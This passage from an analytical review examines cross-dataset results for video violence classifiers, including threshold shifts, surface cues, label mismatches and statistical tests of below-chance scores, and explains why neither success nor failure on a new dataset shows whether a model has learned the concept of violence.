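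The models trained on SCVD and RLVS show most clearly how held-out scores can mislead. They were 98.2% accurate on unseen clips from those two datasets but about 67% accurate on RWF-2000. Training on two different datasets was evidently not enough for them to learn something that also worked on a third.

When Coşkun and colleagues trained on all three datasets, their best model was 93.5% accurate on a mixed test set of 918 clips. This is the one with the bidirectional recurrent head, which processes the frames both forwards and backwards. The 93.5% is an average of very different results, and each of them was much lower when the same design had no training clips from the dataset in question:

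| Test clips from | All three datasets in training | That dataset withheld from training |
|---|---|---|
| SCVD | 99.4% | 73.8% |
| RWF-2000 | 82.8% | 66.7% |
| RLVS | 97.7% | 78.0% |

Accuracy on a dataset fell by about 20 percentage points on average when that dataset was left out of training. The models trained without it also had fewer training clips, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. The same design was 82.8% accurate on RWF-2000 whether it was trained on that dataset alone or with additional clips, probably about 3,000, from SCVD and RLVS.

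The much larger network of Senadeera and colleagues was 94.5% accurate on RWF-2000, so the dataset's labels do not limit accuracy to 82.8%. Coşkun and colleagues suggest that RWF-2000 contains patterns in appearance or motion that their model had not fully learned. A small network may also have too little capacity to benefit from the extra clips, however similar they are to RWF-2000.

### Pooled datasets and withheld datasets

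Several recent papers combine many datasets and then test on unseen clips from the same collection. These tests don't measure how well the model would do on a dataset outside the collection. A network could learn a separate shortcut for each dataset and choose between them using cues about which dataset a clip came from. It would then do well on every dataset in the collection without having learned anything common to all of them.

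*Robust Violence Detection in Heterogeneous Surveillance Videos using a Dual-Branch Spatiotemporal Network* (Aung, Kusakunniran and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine datasets and used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the clips serves once as the test set. Accuracy was 89.07% on Bus Violence and 96.65% on RLVS. Bus Violence has only one bus and ten actors, so the model had almost certainly seen the bus and the actors in training. The paper presents the system as a practical solution for surveillance in uncontrolled environments, and its additional test on Kranok-NV, a dataset kept out of the pool, is more relevant to that claim.

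Senadeera and colleagues merged the four datasets that they had searched for duplicates, which gave 3,664 training clips and 915 test clips. Their model was 95.85% accurate on this test set. They describe the merged collection as a way to improve robustness and generalisability. They kept each dataset's official split, and every dataset had equal numbers of violent and non-violent training clips, so recognising the dataset alone would not have revealed the label. However, all four datasets were in both the training and the test set, so the result does not show how accurate the model would be on a dataset it was not trained on.

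They also trained and tested the model on DVD alone, keeping all clips from the same video on one side of the split. It was only 74.13% accurate, compared with 58% for always guessing non-violent. So held-out scores are not high on every dataset, and a model trained on another dataset would be doing quite well if it reached 65% on DVD.

Some experiments fall between the pooled and the withheld tests because they use clips from the target dataset without their labels. In *Overcoming Domain Shift in Violence Detection with Contrastive Consistency Learning*, Xia, Tan and Zhang (2025) trained five models on RLVS, RWF-2000 or both, and tested them on Hockey Fight and Movies Fight. Letting the models adapt to unlabelled target clips improved results by 5.1% to 9.2% on Hockey Fight and by 5.0% to 12.0% on Movies Fight. They conclude that their method makes models generalise better. This can count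 as a cross-dataset test if they used no target labels to choose the final model. They write that they selected the best-performing model, but don't specify which clips they used to select it.

### Buses and hockey rinks

The most extensive tests on a single target dataset date from 2022, when Ciampi and colleagues trained six network designs on Surveillance Camera Fight, RLVS or RWF-2000 and tested them on all 1,400 clips of Bus Violence. Four designs, including SlowFast and Video Swin Transformer, came from general action recognition and were pretrained on Kinetics. The other two were violence classifiers, including Sudhakaran and Lanz's. Ciampi and colleagues trained each design on colour frames and, separately, on the differences between neighbouring frames. They repeated every training run five times, dividing the source clips differently each time.

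SlowFast did best, and its results with colour frames depended heavily on the source:

| SlowFast trained on | Accuracy | AUC | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance Camera Fight | 76.0% | 0.90 | 42% | 6% |
| RLVS | 59.8% | 0.68 | 77% | 4% |
| RWF-2000 | 58.6% | 0.78 | 83% | 0.4% |

No other design reached 70% accuracy from any source, and the two violence classifiers scored between 50% and 58%. Surveillance Camera Fight produced the best result even though it has only 300 clips and the other two sources have 2,000 each.

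Most of the errors were misses. After training on RWF-2000, every design missed more than 82% of the violent bus clips and raised almost no false alarms. Different labelling could explain some of the misses, because Bus Violence includes robbery and damage to the bus, while Surveillance Camera Fight is labelled for fights only. Ciampi and colleagues instead suggest that the causes were changing light, difficult camera angles and poor image quality. They conclude that the networks cannot generalise to scenes that are similar in concept but look different. They attribute the better results of the action-recognition designs to Kinetics pretraining.

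*In the Wild Video Violence Detection* (Ciampi, Santiago and colleagues, 2024) added Hockey Fight as a second target dataset. Without adaptation to hockey, models trained on Surveillance Camera Fight were 52% to 70% accurate, those trained on RWF-2000 62% to 77%, and those trained on RLVS 53% to 82%. Surveillance Camera Fight had been the best training dataset for buses in 2022, but it was the worst for hockey. None of these three datasets may be the best for training models to detect violence in general.

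SlowFast trained on RLVS made opposite errors on hockey and bus footage. It flagged 75% of ordinary hockey play as violent and missed only 3% of the fights. In the same paper, it flagged 1% of the harmless bus clips and missed 99% of the violent ones. A rule based on the amount of movement might explain this difference, since hockey players are always moving fast and passengers mostly are not. But any such rule would have to depend on the training dataset, because after training on RWF-2000, SlowFast flagged only 1% of ordinary hockey play and missed 71% of the fights.

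Ciampi and colleagues describe these results as moderate for hockey and very poor for buses. They attribute both results to differences between the source and target datasets, which they try to reduce by adapting the classifier with unlabelled target clips. The best accuracies after adaptation were 85% on hockey and 63% on buses.

### One pairing with two results

That 63% is surprising, because SlowFast had already reached 76% on Bus Violence in 2022 without any adaptation. The later paper gives a far lower figure for the same design, source and target. So does a paper from the year between, by Ciampi, Santiago and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Video Violence Detection in the Wild*. These are the three published results for SlowFast trained on Surveillance Camera Fight and tested on Bus Violence, with the standard deviation across runs:

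| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% ± 5 | 55% ± 1 | 55% ± 3 |
| AUC | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.02 | 0.62 ± 0.03 |
| Miss rate | 42% ± 17 | 62% ± 35 | 62% ± 5 |
| False alarm rate | 6% ± 7 | 27% ± 32 | 27% ± 5 |
| Stated pretraining | Kinetics-400 | ImageNet | Kinetics-400 |
| Runs | Five | Three | Three, or five for some results |
| Test clips | All 1,400 | Bus Violence | One part of Bus Violence |

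The 2024 paper reserved some of the bus clips for adaptation and tested on the rest, but this split can't explain a fall of 21 points. Even with only 400 test clips, the choice of clips would usually shift accuracy by two or three points. The split also can't explain why the 2023 paper, which doesn't describe one, has the same low figures.

A difference in pretraining is a more likely explanation. In 2023, Ciampi and colleagues wrote that they had started every model from a version pretrained on ImageNet, to make the comparison fair. ResNet (2+1)D and Video Swin Transformer, which like SlowFast had started from Kinetics in 2022, also fell sharply, from AUCs of about 0.79 to 0.54 and 0.50 respectively. The two violence classifiers, which had no Kinetics pretraining in 2022, kept the same results to two decimals. If this explanation is right, the 2024 paper reprinted results from ImageNet-pretrained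 models and mislabelled them as Kinetics-pretrained. This is an inference that only the original training records could confirm.

Other details in the 2024 paper are also hard to reconcile. It lists frame differences as the input for the two violence classifiers, but the numbers match the 2022 results for colour frames. It also reports using five runs instead of three where the earlier results had varied a lot. Yet all the SlowFast averages in the table are unchanged, while the standard deviation of the false alarm rate fell from 32 points to 5. Adding two runs to the original three could not have reduced it below about 23.

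SlowFast's score on a new dataset depends not only on the model and the two datasets but also on pretraining and other choices that papers often describe in a single line. Neither the good 2022 result, after training on 300 surveillance clips, nor the poor 2024 result on bus footage is therefore enough by itself to show how much SlowFast learned about violence. If Kinetics pretraining made the difference, much of the successful transfer came from features that SlowFast had before it saw any clip labelled as violent.

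Chance also affects these results. In 2022, changing only which of the 300 source clips were used for training moved the miss rate by 17 points in a typical run. Hasibuan and colleagues used a single random seed, and Coşkun and colleagues give one value per model, so their individual figures are probably less certain than they look. Patterns that recur across several models within one experiment are more trustworthy, such as the poor transfer from RLVS to SCVD, which occurred with all three temporal heads.

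### Scores for individual frames

Other experiments use long videos and score every frame. *Transformer and Adaptive Threshold Sliding Window for Improving Violence Detection in Videos* (Rendón-Segador, Álvarez-García and Soria-Morillo, 2024) tested CrimeNet, a transformer that classifies frames by their optical flow, the apparent motion from one frame to the next. CrimeNet was almost 100% accurate on each of ten datasets when it was trained and tested on the same one. When it was trained on either NTU CCTV-Fights or UBI-Fights, two datasets of real fights, and tested on eight others, the AUC fell to between 70% and 81%.

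Both sets of figures need some caution. CrimeNet's AUC of 99.98% on UCF-Crime is remarkable, since the best other methods in the paper's comparison reach 87% to 88%. If the cross-validation divided frames instead of whole videos, CrimeNet would have trained on frames almost identical to those in the test. The cross-dataset AUCs may not be AUCs, because the paper also gives one for non-violent excerpts from three films, and an AUC requires both violent and non-violent examples. For those excerpts, the figure is 100% minus the error rate.

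Rendón-Segador and colleagues attribute the drop to the small share of violent frames in most datasets. They added a second model that takes a sequence of CrimeNet's yes-or-no decisions and relabels the whole sequence as violent or non-violent. This raised the 16 cross-dataset figures to between 89% and 95%, and they conclude that the second model effectively solves the problem.

That is a real improvement for someone who wants a working detector, but it didn't change what CrimeNet responds to. If a classifier is right about 75% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 100 frames would be right almost every time, because violent and non-violent frames come in long runs. The improvement suggests that many of CrimeNet's errors were scattered among correct decisions. The choice between scoring single frames and whole sequences can therefore change a transfer result by up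 to 23 points with the same classifier.

*RefineVAD* (2025) describes a system for finding unusual events in long videos and reports its average precision on XD-Violence as 88.66% after training on that dataset and 77.56% after training on UCF-Crime. Average precision is the share of flagged frames that are correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to loose. CrimeNet's corresponding figures were 99.95% and 70.10%. CrimeNet scored higher than RefineVAD when trained on XD-Violence but lower when trained on UCF-Crime, although the test procedures probably differed. Rendón-Segador and colleagues treat CrimeNet's 70% as a serious failure to generalise, while *RefineVAD* presents its system's 78% as robust transfer.

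A cross-dataset score is easier to judge against a lower bound, such as the same model's score before any training on violence. *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization* (2026) reports both scores for a video-language model trained on SafeWatch-Bench, a video safety dataset, and tested on XD-Violence with that dataset's category definitions in the prompt. The overlap between predicted and correct categories was 80.51% after the safety training, but it was already 76.54% before.

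## Why neither success nor failure on a new dataset settles the question

The models that Coşkun and colleagues trained on SCVD and RLVS were about 98% accurate on unseen clips from those two datasets and about 67% accurate on RWF-2000. The lower accuracy on RWF-2000 doesn't show that the models learned surface cues, because both figures could come from a model that relies entirely on a cue, one that has learned the concept of violence, or one that uses a bit of each.

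### Three models with the same scores

Suppose a surface cue agrees with the label in a share s of source clips and a share t of target clips, meaning that violent clips have the cue and non-violent clips lack it. A model that uses only the cue is right whenever the two agree, so its accuracy is s on held-out source clips and t on target clips. With s = 0.98 and t = 0.67, it matches the results on RWF-2000 without responding to violence.

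Now take a model that responds only to violence. It is right 98% of the time when it can make out what people are doing, and it guesses when it can't. If everything is clear in the source but only a share v of target clips is clear, its target accuracy is

0.98·v + 0.5·(1 − v),

which is 0.67 when v is about 0.35.

A third model decides a share k of clips by what people do and the rest by the cue. If its judgements of what people do are right in a share h of target clips, its target accuracy is

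k·h + (1 − k)·t.

| Model | Source accuracy | Assumptions about the target | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 98% | Cue agrees with the label in 67% of clips | 67% |
| Violence only | 98% | Violence is clear in 35% of clips | 67% |
| Mixture, k = 0.4 | 98% | h = 0.80, cue agrees in 58% of clips | 67% |

The mixture has three unknowns, but the transfer test gives only one number. The held-out score doesn't help, because if both ways of deciding are right 98% of the time on the source dataset, held-out accuracy is 98% for any value of k.

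The same small network was only 78.5% to 82.8% accurate on RWF-2000 when Coşkun and colleagues trained it on RWF-2000 itself. If about 81% is the best it can do on this footage, then difficult footage accounts for 17 of the 31 points lost, which leaves 14 for surface cues, different labels and everything else. The 17 is more likely too low than too high, because a network trained on RWF-2000 gets practice with its dark and distant scenes. It can also use any surface cues in RWF-2000, so its score may overstate how well it can recognise violence there. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes an extreme case with medical data, in which a model trained on data like the test data scored exceptionally well only because it relied completely on a false cue that the researchers had planted in the data.

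### Equal on held-out clips, different elsewhere

If the held-out score is the same for every value of k, it gives no reason to prefer a model that responds to violence. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Such models may behave very differently on other data.

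They distinguish this from cases where a dataset practically forces a model to use a cue. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors drew around suspicious lesions. The ink may have reflected things the doctors knew that the picture didn't show, so a model that ignored it would have had a lower held-out score. When a training procedure is underspecified, a model that ignores the cue would score just as well, and whether the procedure produces such a model is partly luck.

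D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. On photographs from a camera type absent from their training data, the copies' AUCs varied more than on the standard test set, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller number of photographs didn't explain this. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but markedly different probabilities for the fifth. If this happened with two copies of a violence classifier, the same threshold could suit one and produce mostly false alarms with the other.

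D'Amour and colleagues also measured reliance on a shortcut directly. They trained 100 language models to score how similar two sentences are, again changing only the random numbers. The models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated occupations with women or men. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. So models that were almost equally good at the task differed a lot in how much they relied on gender.

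A transfer result therefore describes one trained copy of a network, and another copy might do better or worse. Comparing copies also gives a hint about the cause of a poor result, since underspecification makes copies differ, while harder footage should affect them all. The three models of Coşkun and colleagues scored within one percentage point of each other on RWF-2000, which suggests a shared problem. It could lie in the training clips, the target clips or the pretrained image network that all three use. But three models trained once each are a small sample.

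### Good ranking, wrong threshold

In 2024, Ciampi and colleagues tested a Video Swin Transformer on Hockey Fight after it had been trained on Surveillance Camera Fight. It was 52% accurate, flagging 94% of ordinary play as violent and missing 1% of the fights. But its AUC was 0.89, which means fights generally scored higher than ordinary play. The failure was a threshold shift, with nearly all clips scoring above the threshold.

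How accurate could the model have been with a better threshold? Assume that the scores of violent and non-violent clips follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their means are d standard deviations apart. The difference between a random violent score and a random non-violent one then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An AUC of 0.89 gives d / √2 = 1.227 and d = 1.73. With equally many violent and non-violent clips, the best threshold is halfway between the two means, and the accuracy there is

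Φ(d / 2) = Φ(0.867) ≈ 0.81.

The assumption of equal spread is doubtful here. If it held, with d = 1.73, a threshold low enough to flag 94% of ordinary play would miss about one fight in 2,000, but the reported miss rate is one in 100. Averaging over three training runs may have caused some of the mismatch.

A weaker estimate needs no assumption about the distributions. Let J be the largest difference, at any threshold, between the share of fights caught and the false alarm rate. The curve that defines the AUC never rises more than J above the diagonal, so the AUC is at most 1 − (1 − J)² / 2. For an AUC of 0.89, J must be at least 0.53, so the best accuracy, (1 + J) / 2, is at least 77%.

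The same two calculations can be applied to other transfer results, assuming equal classes:

| Classifier and test | AUC | Reported accuracy | Best accuracy, at least | Best accuracy, normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Swin Transformer, Surveillance Camera Fight to Hockey Fight | 0.89 | 52% | 77% | 81% |
| SlowFast, RLVS to Hockey Fight | 0.92 | 61% | 80% | 84% |
| A 3D convolutional network, RWF-2000 to Bus Violence | 0.85 | 55% | 73% | 77% |
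| Bidirectional recurrent model, SCVD to RLVS | 0.84 | 63% | 72% | 76% |
| Bidirectional recurrent model, SCVD and RLVS to RWF-2000 | 0.77 | 67% | 66% | 70% |

The first three rows are from Ciampi and colleagues and the last two from Coşkun and colleagues. A poor threshold explains much of the low accuracy in the first four rows, but only about three points of it in the last, where the model ranks the clips badly.

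Finding the best threshold requires labelled clips from the target dataset, so the estimates in the last two columns are not cross-dataset results. Flagging the higher-scoring half of the clips needs no labels, but it works only because the researchers made half of each dataset violent. That proportion isn't guaranteed in the footage a control room receives.

A surface cue can itself cause a threshold shift. The earlier formula, score = a·V + b·C, shows how this happens when a = 0.4 for violence and b = 0.6 for fast movement. In hockey, nearly everyone moves fast, so C is +1 in fights and ordinary play alike. Fights score 1.0 and ordinary play scores 0.2. Both are above zero, so the model flags every clip and is 50% accurate, although its AUC is 1. On a quiet bus where C is always −1, fights would score −0.2 and everything else −1.0, so the model would flag nothing. The 3D network in the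 table made this second kind of error, missing 89% of the violent bus clips with a false alarm rate of 1%.

Judged by accuracy alone, the model in this example would seem unable to recognise fights, while its dependence on fast movement wouldn't be visible from the AUC alone. The hockey results show that Video Swin Transformer could separate most fights from play, but they don't show what it used to tell them apart.

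### Failing because the labels differ

A model can also fail because the target dataset counts different acts as violent. In Bus Violence, Ciampi and colleagues included theft and tearing at the bus's equipment, while Surveillance Camera Fight is labelled only for fights. Suppose half the target clips are violent, and a share m of those show only acts the source labels don't cover. A perfect detector of the source's kind of violence would miss that share and make no other mistakes, so its accuracy would be 1 − m/2. If fights, theft and damage each made up a third of the violent bus clips, m would be 2/3 and a perfect fight detector would be 67% accurate.

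Ciampi and colleagues don't give that breakdown, but their results suggest that labels are not the main problem. A fight detector that couldn't tell theft or damage from ordinary behaviour would rank those clips above ordinary ones only half the time. If they made up a share m of the violent clips, its AUC would be at most 1 − m / 2. In 2022, SlowFast reached an AUC of 0.90 after training on Surveillance Camera Fight, which would make m at most 0.2. But it missed 42% of the violent clips, more than theft and damage could account for. The share could be larger if SlowFast tends to score theft and damage above ordinary behaviour, but then a lower threshold would catch many of those clips.

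The comparison between source datasets also suggests that label differences were not the main cause of the missed violent clips. Cheng and colleagues accepted robbery and assault as violence in RWF-2000, so its labels should suit Bus Violence better than those of Surveillance Camera Fight. But with colour frames, all six network designs missed more violent clips after training on RWF-2000 than after training on Surveillance Camera Fight.

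The mismatch could matter more on other datasets. *Detection, Retrieval, and Explanation Unified* (2025) lists car accidents and explosions among the six categories of XD-Violence. Cheng and colleagues say that the definition of violence in VSD, a dataset of violent film scenes, also covers fire, car chases and screams. A classifier trained on street fights has not been trained to flag car chases, so missing them would lower its score without showing whether it recognises fights. Reporting results for each category would separate missed car chases from missed fights, since a fight detector should still do well on the fights.

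Some labels are wrong or debatable. *CUE-Net* (Senadeera, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows an RLVS clip that the dataset wrongly labels as violent, so the classifier's correct answer of non-violent counted as an error. In an RWF-2000 test clip, a man makes punching movements without really being in a fight. The classifier flagged it as violent, the mistake one would expect from a rule based on arm movements. But wrong labels can't explain drops of 30 points. The same classifier made only two errors on the 400 clips in the RLVS test set (99.5% accuracy), so very few of those labels can be arbitrary.

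### Failing because the violence is hard to see

The same paper shows a fight in RWF-2000 that is far from the camera and fills only a small part of the frame. Shrinking the video makes such a fight even harder to see. When a 1080-pixel-high frame is reduced to 224 pixels, the size Coşkun and colleagues used, a person who was 100 pixels tall becomes about 21 pixels tall. An arm might then be two or three pixels wide, and a punch could be almost invisible.

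Cropping a video to the area with people makes them larger in the frame. When Senadeera and colleagues added this step to several networks trained on their four merged datasets, accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. Those networks had presumably already learned to handle distant scenes from the merged data. A network trained on close-ups might gain more.

Poor image quality alone can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and tested them on ordinary photographs and on degraded versions of the same photographs. Average accuracy was 76% on the originals, 20% after heavy pixelation and 10% after heavy motion blur. A much larger classifier scored 86% on the originals, 56% after pixelation and 52% after blur. The objects and backgrounds were the same, so neither a changed definition of the categories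 nor a missing background cue can explain the drop.

Such a failure counts against a classifier only if people can still recognise the fight in the blurred clip, because a classifier with the concept of violence, in the behavioural sense, should then recognise it too. If people can't, the label must come from something the clip no longer shows clearly, and missing it isn't evidence of a shortcut. It would therefore help to know how accurately people classify the clips at the size and frame rate the classifier receives.

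Ciampi and colleagues attribute the poor results on Bus Violence to light, camera angles and image quality, but their experiment doesn't isolate any of these. They could compare the miss rates for the three cameras on the bus. A much higher miss rate at 352 by 288 pixels than at 1280 by 960 would support their explanation, although the cameras also differ in position and one has a fisheye lens.

### Succeeding with a shared cue

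A model that relies only on a surface cue does well on a new dataset if the cue usually agrees with the label there. Suppose vigorous movement agrees with the label in 95% of source clips and 90% of target clips. A model that measured only movement would be 95% accurate on held-out source clips and 90% accurate on the target. This would look like excellent generalisation, but the model would also label vigorous dancing and football as violent.

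Fast movement is a likely shared cue because fights almost everywhere involve it. Fights also bring people close together, often attract a crowd, and may make the person filming run or flinch. These cues remain when the city or camera changes, so separating them from violence requires non-violent clips that have them or violent clips that lack them.

The best transfer result on Bus Violence is open to this explanation. In 2022, SlowFast had an AUC of 0.896 both when it used colour frames and when it was trained and tested only on the differences between neighbouring frames. These differences remove most of what stays still, such as seats and walls, and keep the outlines of what moves. So SlowFast evidently didn't need the colours or the fixed background to do well. But a real fight detector and a crude motion detector would presumably both use movement, and the non-violent passengers in Bus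 Violence only sit, stand or walk. A test with dancing or hurrying passengers might have distinguished the two.

Benchmarks in other areas have the same weakness. *Spawrious* (2023) observes that several popular tests of generalisation for image classifiers change the pictures without reversing the false correlations in the training data. In one satellite-image benchmark, for example, the test images are several years newer than the training images. A model could pass such a test while still relying on those correlations.

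XD-Violence is better in one respect. *Not only Look, but also Listen* (2020), the paper that introduced it, reports that its makers collected many non-violent videos with backgrounds like those of the violent ones, so that classifiers couldn't rely on the scene. If the backgrounds match well, a model that uses only the background should get a t near 0.5 and do badly. But matching backgrounds doesn't remove cues from movement, crowding or editing.

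### Succeeding with familiar videos

A classifier may also score well on a new dataset because the source and target share videos, which is plausible when both were collected from YouTube with similar searches. NTU searched for terms such as "CCTV Fight", "Violence" and "Surveillance" to build CCTV-Fights, and Cheng and colleagues used much the same terms for RWF-2000. The two groups could easily have found some of the same fights.

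Comparing web addresses isn't enough to find overlap between datasets. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017) reports that keeping only one clip from each YouTube link still left many duplicates, because people reuse parts of other videos in compilations and adverts. The content of the clips was then compared. Compilations of fights are common on YouTube, so violence datasets probably have this problem too.

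Direct evidence suggests that shared videos have little effect on transfer scores, at least for the datasets that Senadeera and colleagues checked. They found a single RLVS test clip in the RWF-2000 training set, which could change accuracy on RLVS by only a quarter of a percentage point. Even if 10% of target clips were also in the source dataset and a model classified all of them correctly, 67% accuracy on the rest would give an overall accuracy of about 70%. Shared videos could account for a few points of a transfer score, but not for an AUC of 0.90.

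Pretraining data is harder to check because the collections are so large. *MDMMT* (2021), a paper on finding videos from written descriptions, estimates that the pretraining collection HowTo100M may contain about 300 videos from the test set of MSRVTT, a common benchmark, or 10% of that test set. For photographs, *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that every benchmark it examined had some images in the pretraining collections. Across its comparisons, identical images usually made up less than 3%, and near-identical ones up to 7%.

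Pretraining data can include a clip without its label. Pretraining on ImageNet, for example, teaches a network nothing about which clips someone later called violent. The risk of exposure to labels is greater for models pretrained on videos with their titles or captions. Researchers often found violent clips by searching for words like "fight", so a clip's title may amount to its label. This is an inference, and nobody appears to have checked the violence datasets for it.

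Pretraining can also expose a network to scenes like those in the target dataset without including any of its clips. Kinetics has a class for playing ice hockey, so a network pretrained on it has already learned something about rinks and players before it is tested on Hockey Fight. If it does well, training on the violence dataset may have done little more than teach it to use features it already had. That would still be a success for anyone who needs a detector, but it wouldn't show that a few hundred labelled fights had taught the network a general concept of violence.

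### Scores below chance

An AUC clearly below 0.5 would be more informative than an ordinary failure. Blurry footage or unfamiliar scenes push a model towards guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. A model falls below that only if it tends to score non-violent clips higher than violent ones, which suggests that it relies on a cue whose link to violence has reversed in the new dataset. In the toy model, this means t is less than 0.5. If the cue is wrong equally often for violent and non-violent clips, the AUC of a cue-only model equals t.

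In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, the researchers deliberately created a very strong false correlation in the training data and reversed it in the test data. Ordinary training produced models that relied on the correlation completely and did worse than chance. Training methods meant to improve generalisation helped, but the results were still quite poor compared with those of a model trained without the false correlation.

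Hasibuan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.448 for training on Movies Fight and testing on RLVS, the violence-classifier result that looks most like a reversal. Picture quality could plausibly be the cue that reversed. The fights in Movies Fight come from professionally shot films, while many of those in RLVS come from surveillance cameras and passers-by. A model that had learned to associate sharp, well-lit pictures with violence might score the everyday scenes in RLVS higher than the fights.

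Before looking for a cause, one should check that the score is really below chance, which depends on the number of test clips. The published figures fit a test set of 206 clips, 105 of them violent, rather than the full 2,000 clips of RLVS. With 2,000 clips, accuracy could change only in steps of 0.05 percentage points, so 49.51% would be impossible.

With n₁ violent and n₀ non-violent clips, a model that guesses has an AUC whose standard error is

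√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀)] = √[207 / (12 × 105 × 101)] ≈ 0.040.

The reported AUC is 0.052 below 0.5, or 1.3 standard errors. A model that only guessed would be at least this far above or below 0.5 about one time in five, so chance is enough to explain the result. The usual formula for an AUC other than 0.5 gives nearly the same standard error and a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.53. With the full 2,000 clips, the standard error would have been about 0.013, and the same AUC would have been four standard errors below 0.5.

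Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it doesn't account for dependence between clips or variation between training runs. The Movies Fight model also had the lowest AUC of the four, and the lowest of several results is more likely to be low by chance.

Clear reversals seem to be rare. In the tests on buses and hockey that Ciampi and colleagues published in 2022 and 2024, the lowest average AUC is 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the models relied on surface cues, those cues mostly lost their value in the new datasets or kept some of it, as one would expect of a cue like fast movement, which seldom indicates that people are not fighting.

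### How much a pass or a failure should count

A test result is evidence for one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. The likelihood ratio, which measures this, is the chance of the result if the model has the concept of violence divided by its chance if the model uses only surface cues. Multiplying the prior odds that the model has the concept by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

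Suppose that passing means an AUC of at least 0.8 on the target dataset, so that a threshold shift can't cause a failure. A model that has learned the concept of violence might pass 80% of the time, since problems with the footage or labels sometimes make it fail. A cue-only model might pass 50% of the time, because its cue is often useful in the target dataset too. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, which raises a 50% belief that the model has the concept to 62%. A failure has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which lowers the same 50% belief to 29%.

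The chances are illustrative, but changing them shows what makes a test useful:

| Kind of target | Pass rate with the concept | Pass rate with cues only | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new dataset | 80% | 50% | 62% | 29% |
| New dataset with the same cue | 80% | 75% | 52% | 44% |
| Dataset that breaks the cue | 75% | 5% | 94% | 21% |

The second row may fairly describe testing for fights on a bus where everyone else sits, stands or walks, so a pass there should hardly change anyone's mind. In the third row, the cue no longer predicts the label, so a cue-only model has little chance of passing, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is 15. The pass rate for a model that has learned the concept is slightly lower because clips that break a cue, such as fights with little movement, may be unusual and difficult.

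Passing several ordinary tests is weaker evidence if the same surface cue works in all of them. Three independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, would give a combined ratio of about 4.1 and raise the probability that the model has learned violence from 50% to 80%. But the passes are not independent if fights involve fast movement in all three datasets. A model that passed the first test by measuring movement would probably pass the others the same way, so they would add very little evidence.

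The calculation also depends on which cue the test breaks. On a dataset with well-matched backgrounds, a model that uses only the background would have perhaps a 5% chance of passing, while one that uses only movement might still pass half the time. If a model that had learned the concept of violence passed 75% of the time, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 15 against the background model and 1.5 against the movement model. The two-way comparison also leaves out models that use both violence and a cue. A model that gives violence slightly more weight than the cue could pass even when the cue is broken, but fail when blur or distance makes the violence harder to detect.

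## Tests that remove motion, people, background or the violent event

A cross-dataset score doesn't show which features of the footage produced it. Researchers can narrow this down by removing part of the footage, such as the movement, the people or the fight itself, and measuring how well a model still classifies the videos. If it can still tell violent videos from harmless ones after the violence is removed, it is using other cues in the videos.

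He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016), in *Human Action Recognition without Human*, applied this idea to UCF101 to test whether the background alone was enough to classify the actions. They found that it clearly helped. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019) turns the idea into a training method. Software finds the people in a clip and paints over them with the frame's average colour. The network is then trained to make uncertain predictions about the action in these clips, because it shouldn't be able to identify the action without the evidence for it.

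That standard is a little too strict, because people can often name an action from the background too. *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose between five possible actions for each video. They were right 98% of the time with the original videos, 94% when only the body was visible and 76% when only the background was. Guessing would give 20%. A swimming pool is good evidence of swimming, so a model can reasonably score well when the people are removed. But the participants did much better with bodies than with backgrounds, and a violence classifier should too.

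### One frame instead of many

A still picture of a raised arm could show a punch, a wave or a stretch. A network that receives one frame per clip therefore lacks much of what distinguishes a fight, apart from the blur that a fast arm can leave. In 2024, Ciampi and colleagues included two such networks in their tests, VGG16 and ResNet50. Both started from ImageNet pretraining and classified a clip from one randomly chosen frame. After training on RWF-2000, VGG16 was 75% accurate on Hockey Fight, with an AUC of 0.87. None of the eight video models in the comparison did as well:

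| Trained on | VGG16, one frame | ResNet50, one frame | Eight video models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWF-2000 | 75%, AUC 0.87 | 65%, AUC 0.75 | 62–73%, AUC 0.69–0.79 |
| RLVS | 78%, AUC 0.89 | 75%, AUC 0.86 | 53–79%, AUC 0.56–0.92 |
| Surveillance Camera Fight | 54%, AUC 0.69 | 56%, AUC 0.60 | 52–68%, AUC 0.62–0.89 |

VGG16's lead depended on the training dataset. It was about as accurate as the best video model after training on RLVS, and close to chance after training on Surveillance Camera Fight. ResNet50 also received a single frame, but it was 10 points less accurate than VGG16 after training on RWF-2000. The choice of image network evidently mattered about as much as access to motion. A cleaner test would compare one frame with many in the same network.

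Ciampi and colleagues also scored the frames of a clip separately and kept the highest score, which uses more of the clip but still ignores their order. For each source dataset, the most accurate model without adaptation was one of these frame-by-frame networks, two to four points ahead of the best video model. But a video model had the higher AUC for two of the three sources, so part of the accuracy advantage probably comes from a more suitable threshold.

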